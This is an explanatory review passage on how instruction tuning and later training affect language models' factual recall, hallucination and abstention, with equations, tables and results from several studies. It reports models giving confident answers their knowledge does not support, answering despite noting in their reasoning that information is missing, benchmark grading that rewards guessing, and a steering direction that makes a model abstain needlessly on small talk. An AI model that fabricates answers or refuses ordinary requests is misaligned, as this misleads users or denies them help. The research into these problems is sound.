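The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when it could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown examples out of the tuning set would have made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes the model had memorised the whole set, and the unknown examples now lowered its accuracy. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%.

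Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the model's accuracy, in per cent, over the course of training:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the size of the tuning set, and the other two terms count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half of the set is unknown, learning all the unknown examples lowers accuracy by about four points, which matches the fall they observed. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

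The harm also reached seven kinds of question absent from the tuning set, where it was a little over a third as strong. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers its knowledge did not support. That would be an unwelcome kind of disposition to answer.

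Another of their results is better evidence that answering and knowing come from different stages of training. They tuned one model on unknown facts only. When they stopped early, it got 95.6% of the highly known test questions right, compared with 98.7% for a model tuned only on highly known facts. None of its examples had given it practice at recalling something it knew, yet it recalled nearly all of it. (After 50 passes the figure was down to 55.8%.)

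The choice of facts mattered more where the model's knowledge was unreliable. On maybe-known questions, a model tuned on maybe-known facts scored 69.9%, and one tuned on highly known facts scored 60.1%. Both sets teach the same format, so format can't explain the difference. Tuning on maybe-known facts seems to make recall more reliable. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches more than style, even though most knowledge comes from pretraining.

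### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one base model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They kept some highly known facts out of the tuning set and tracked whether the model could still recall them. With Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on these facts reached 93% within the first two passes, then fell to 78% as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the tuning set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

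The cause may be that the model copies the habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer. If so, the harm should depend on how much unknown material the model learns, not on the names involved. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places and varied only the names. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

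| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced with random ones | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented places, the fall was 39 points for name-like places and at most four for identifiers, although the model learned both kinds perfectly. The likely cause is interference between similar memories. In Kaplan and colleagues' simplified account, a model stores each fact by linking an internal vector for the subject, *k*, to an output vector for the answer, *u*. One training step on a new fact with answer *a* changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject by

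$$\delta_y=\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece as well, because the model represents the two names similarly. An identifier hardly overlaps with Milan, so learning its country leaves Milan almost alone.

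This is good evidence that copying a habit of guessing is not the main reason models forget. It is weaker evidence on whether tuning teaches them to guess, because the experiment scored only facts the model had known beforehand. A model with a strong habit of guessing would get those right if it still remembered them.

Kaplan and colleagues also taught a model to answer questions while adding hardly any new facts. They updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and froze the rest. The model then answered 95% of the known tuning questions correctly but learned only 1% of the unknown facts, and it kept 93% of the known facts outside the tuning set. They tried the same method on 15,000 Alpaca examples, which are closer to normal instruction tuning. A judge's preference for the model's responses rose from 38.8% to 47.2%, and its accuracy on a set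 of known facts rose from 82.0% to 86.0%. Ordinary tuning raised the preference slightly more, to 50.5%, but lowered factual accuracy to 79.5%. If instruction tuning worked by teaching new facts, blocking that learning should have reduced the preference by much more than three points.

### Correct answers that make a model worse

*Learning or Self-aligning?* found that models did better when the tuning data agreed with what they already knew, but this could be partly because the questions a base model gets right are easier. The paper also makes a fairer comparison, using only multiple-choice questions that the base model got wrong. One version of the tuning set gave the correct answers, and the other gave the base model's own wrong answers. A model tuned on the wrong answers could learn how to respond from them, but not any facts.

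Tuning on the wrong answers worked better than tuning on the corrections in 45 of 48 comparisons, across four base models and four subjects. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 50.1% on separate history questions after tuning on its own mistakes about history, and 29.4% after tuning on the corrections. When *Learning or Self-aligning?* supplied the relevant facts in the prompt during training, much of the harm disappeared. So the damage came from making the model learn the corrections during tuning, not from the corrections themselves.

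Short factual questions differ greatly from ordinary chat, but experiments with general tuning sets support the same conclusion. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA changed the model's word choices mostly in the first 5% of each sentence, while full fine-tuning changed them throughout the response. Increasing the LoRA training data from 1,000 examples to 326,000 brought no significant improvement.

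Ghosh and colleagues then compared a LoRA model tuned on 1,000 general examples with fully fine-tuned models trained on far more. GPT-4 rated the LoRA model's responses as more factual than those of a model tuned on all 326,000 examples. On medical questions, the LoRA model even beat a model tuned on 52,000 medical examples. This suggests that the larger sets added little usable knowledge. However, they used the same learning rate for both methods, and a rate that suits LoRA may be too high for full fine-tuning, which could account for some of the fully tuned models' worse results.

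They also traced the errors of fully tuned models to the tuning data. At the points where tuning had most changed the model's choice of word, about 81% of the words also appeared in the tuning set. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, since a set of 52,000 responses contains most common words. Their individual examples are more persuasive. In some, the model begins with an accurate answer and then adds made-up details, apparently because it had learned from its tuning data to write at length. A model tuned on simplified versions of the same responses gave shorter answers without the made-up details.

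Developers often take tuning responses from a stronger chatbot, so this is a practical problem. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had already studied such imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Ghosh and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that models pick up the style of the responses, and they report the same lack of gain in knowledge. The published version of their paper adds that the conclusion applies to instruction tuning with the open datasets they used. Fine-tuning on data designed to teach a subject could give different results.

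### Varying pretraining and tuning separately

All of these experiments change the tuning data. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, instead asked what would happen if a model had the pretraining of a large model and the tuning of a small one. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, combines the next-token probabilities of three models:

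$$p(w \mid c)\propto p_{\text{base}}^{\text{large}}(w \mid c)\,\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}}(w \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}^{\text{small}}(w \mid c)}$$

The fraction shows how much tuning raised or lowered the small model's probability for each token *w*, given the preceding text *c*. The method applies that change to the large base model without training it.

Suppose someone asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The question comes from Mitchell and colleagues, but the probabilities here are invented.

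| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Change from tuning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year of birth | 60% | 50% | 2% | × 0.04 | 3% |
| Paris, the right city | 35% | 25% | 49% | × 1.96 | 85% |
| A wrong city | 5% | 25% | 49% | × 1.96 | 12% |

The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but it can't produce the right one. The large base model encodes the correct city but would probably give the year. Combined, the two models give the right answer, using the fact from pretraining in the form learned through tuning.

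Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models, using GPT-4 to judge whether responses were factual and would satisfy a critical user. Combining a large base model with small-scale tuning produced nearly 70% of the gain in factuality that a fully large model had over a fully small one. The reverse combination mostly improved helpfulness. We would expect this division if the disposition account were right, although factuality and helpfulness did not separate perfectly. Llama 2's chat models had also gone through reinforcement learning, so "tuning" here means everything after pretraining.

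### Questions that have no answer

If tuning teaches a model to respond while pretraining determines which facts it has, the model may respond even when it lacks the relevant facts. For example, Gekhman and colleagues tuned a model on a set in which every question had an answer. It then answered 100% of the test questions, although it lacked the facts needed for more than a third of the questions in their data.

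General-purpose models have had more varied training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much prednisone to give it at 5 milligrams per kilogram. A model could pass by saying it didn't know, asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem.

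Scores for declining to answer ranged from near-perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to near zero on a set of medical dialogues. Llama models with 405 billion parameters did about as well as ones with 8 billion, so extra knowledge and ability did not make models better at declining. The scores are approximate because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that judged the responses agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

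Models often write that something is missing and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed such doubts in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) finds the same pattern in Qwen3 models. One of its problems asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to 20 cents after the 16th minute, but never gives the initial rate. When Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that a problem lacked information like this, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

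So failing to notice the problem does not fully explain over-answering. But not knowing an answer is different from facing a question that has none. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and found that the two situations need different signals. Declining whenever confidence in the answer is low can catch likely mistakes, but it does not properly separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests something closer to missing knowledge, using questions about concepts that don't exist. It reports that a model's behaviour on these questions reliably predicts its behaviour on real but rare concepts.

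### Instruction tuning or later training as the cause

The disposition account predicts over-answering, but later training could produce it too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including IFEval, give no credit for "I don't know".

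They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A model with probability *p* of being right should then answer only if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure does better to decline. The argument shows that present grading rewards guessing. It doesn't measure how much of the guessing in existing models comes from that reward.

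Kalai and colleagues also argue that some false answers come from pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing in the data distinguishes a correct date from a plausible wrong one. Tuning may make a model more willing to state a date, but it isn't the only source of the error.

The most direct evidence on when tuning changes how often models decline to answer comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared these versions with the base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Declining became more common in most categories after instruction tuning, and again after training on human preferences. It became less common after the last stage, reinforcement learning on maths and other tasks that a program can mark. In that stage,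 declining a problem with a known answer earns no reward, which is the property that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

Questions with missing context were the exception, as models declined them much less often after the instruction-tuning stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the tuning data contained few such questions. Some of the fall may also be an artefact, because a judge might count a base model as declining when it rambles or writes another question instead of answering directly. If so, the fall would partly reflect the model learning to answer at all.

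Reasoning models fit the explanation based on later training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the instruction-tuned models they came from and found that the reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average. Letting one of them reason at greater length made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining. However, one of the two, DeepSeek R1 Distill, was trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs. Supervised training on reasoning that nearly always ends in an answer may therefore pass on the habit of answering, even if the model itself gets no reinforcement learning.

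Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models answer more, either. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) obtained the opposite effect with a different reward, as its title states. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to put "I don't know" in place of its final answer. What the training rewards seems to matter more than the type of training.

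The prediction therefore holds in the narrow case where every tuning example contains an answer. General instruction tuning data, however, usually include some responses that decline or add caveats, and tuning on them can make a model more cautious overall. The evidence suggests that over-answering in recent reasoning models comes more from later training on problems that always have an answer than from instruction tuning.

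### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

As a remedy, Gekhman and colleagues tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a tuning set where half the questions were unknown to the model.

| Tuning set | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
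| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Wrong answers fell by more than half, but correct answers fell too, so the model was now declining some questions it could have answered. Among questions whose answers it had never seen in tuning, it still distinguished fairly well between those it could answer and those it couldn't, which suggests it was using some internal signal of what it could answer. Training for longer did not lower its accuracy on the questions it answered, as it had before. But the model had learned to decline from thousands of examples, and the test covered the same kinds of question.

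Li and Gu tested whether a single example could be enough, using the payphone problem. They gave a frozen copy of the model an extra instruction to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise to abstain. They then trained the model to behave, without the instruction, as the copy did with it. For a question *x*, an instruction *c* and a response *y* of *T* tokens that the model itself writes, training minimises the average difference between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

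$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here θ₀ stands for the frozen copy's parameters. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are the same. Training took ten steps, with 32 responses to the same problem in each. The test had 744 questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science.

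| Qwen3-4B | Answerable questions, correct | Unanswerable questions, declined |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed questions | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| Trained on the payphone problem with the missing rate restored | 90.3% | 45.8% |

The restored version is a control because it has almost the same words and the same arithmetic. Training on it did not improve the model's handling of unanswerable questions, so the model must have learned from the missing information. Training on short problems with no mathematics also raised the rate of declining, to 77% on average. Qwen3-8B improved about as much as the 4B model, and Qwen3-1.7B improved less, from 53.5% to 64.1%.

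The "one example" result is less surprising than it sounds, because the model learned from 320 of its own responses, and the general instruction to abstain determined what it learned from each token. The payphone problem only provided a case in which to apply that instruction. Some other unanswerable problems had no effect. Li and Gu propose choosing the problems on which the outputs of the model and its instructed copy differ most, but the payphone problem ranked 541st of 599 by that measure and still worked better than the two top-ranked problems. The 86.1% may therefore be partly due to a lucky choice of problem. Even so, the model declined more often on history and science after training on one problem about a phone call, so the change was clearly not limited to one topic.

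The effect of this training may be limited to one type of question. All of the training concerned questions that lacked necessary information, and *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* gives reason to doubt that it would also teach a model to decline when the model itself lacks the knowledge to answer. The models that An and colleagues trained on responses alone had learned a different behaviour, refusing dangerous requests.

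Tuned models do appear to have a general mechanism for declining to answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a single direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to abstaining on question-answering tests. Adding this direction raised the rate of abstention to between 88% and 98% on three new sets of questions: subjective ones, ambiguous ones and ones about recent events. Subtracting it lowered the rate to 8% or less. Adding it also raised the rate on small talk, where there was no reason to abstain, from at most 14% to between 64% and 90%. A Llama model that had given a friendly reply to "Hey man, what's up?" responded, after the direction was added, that there was no earlier conversation or context.
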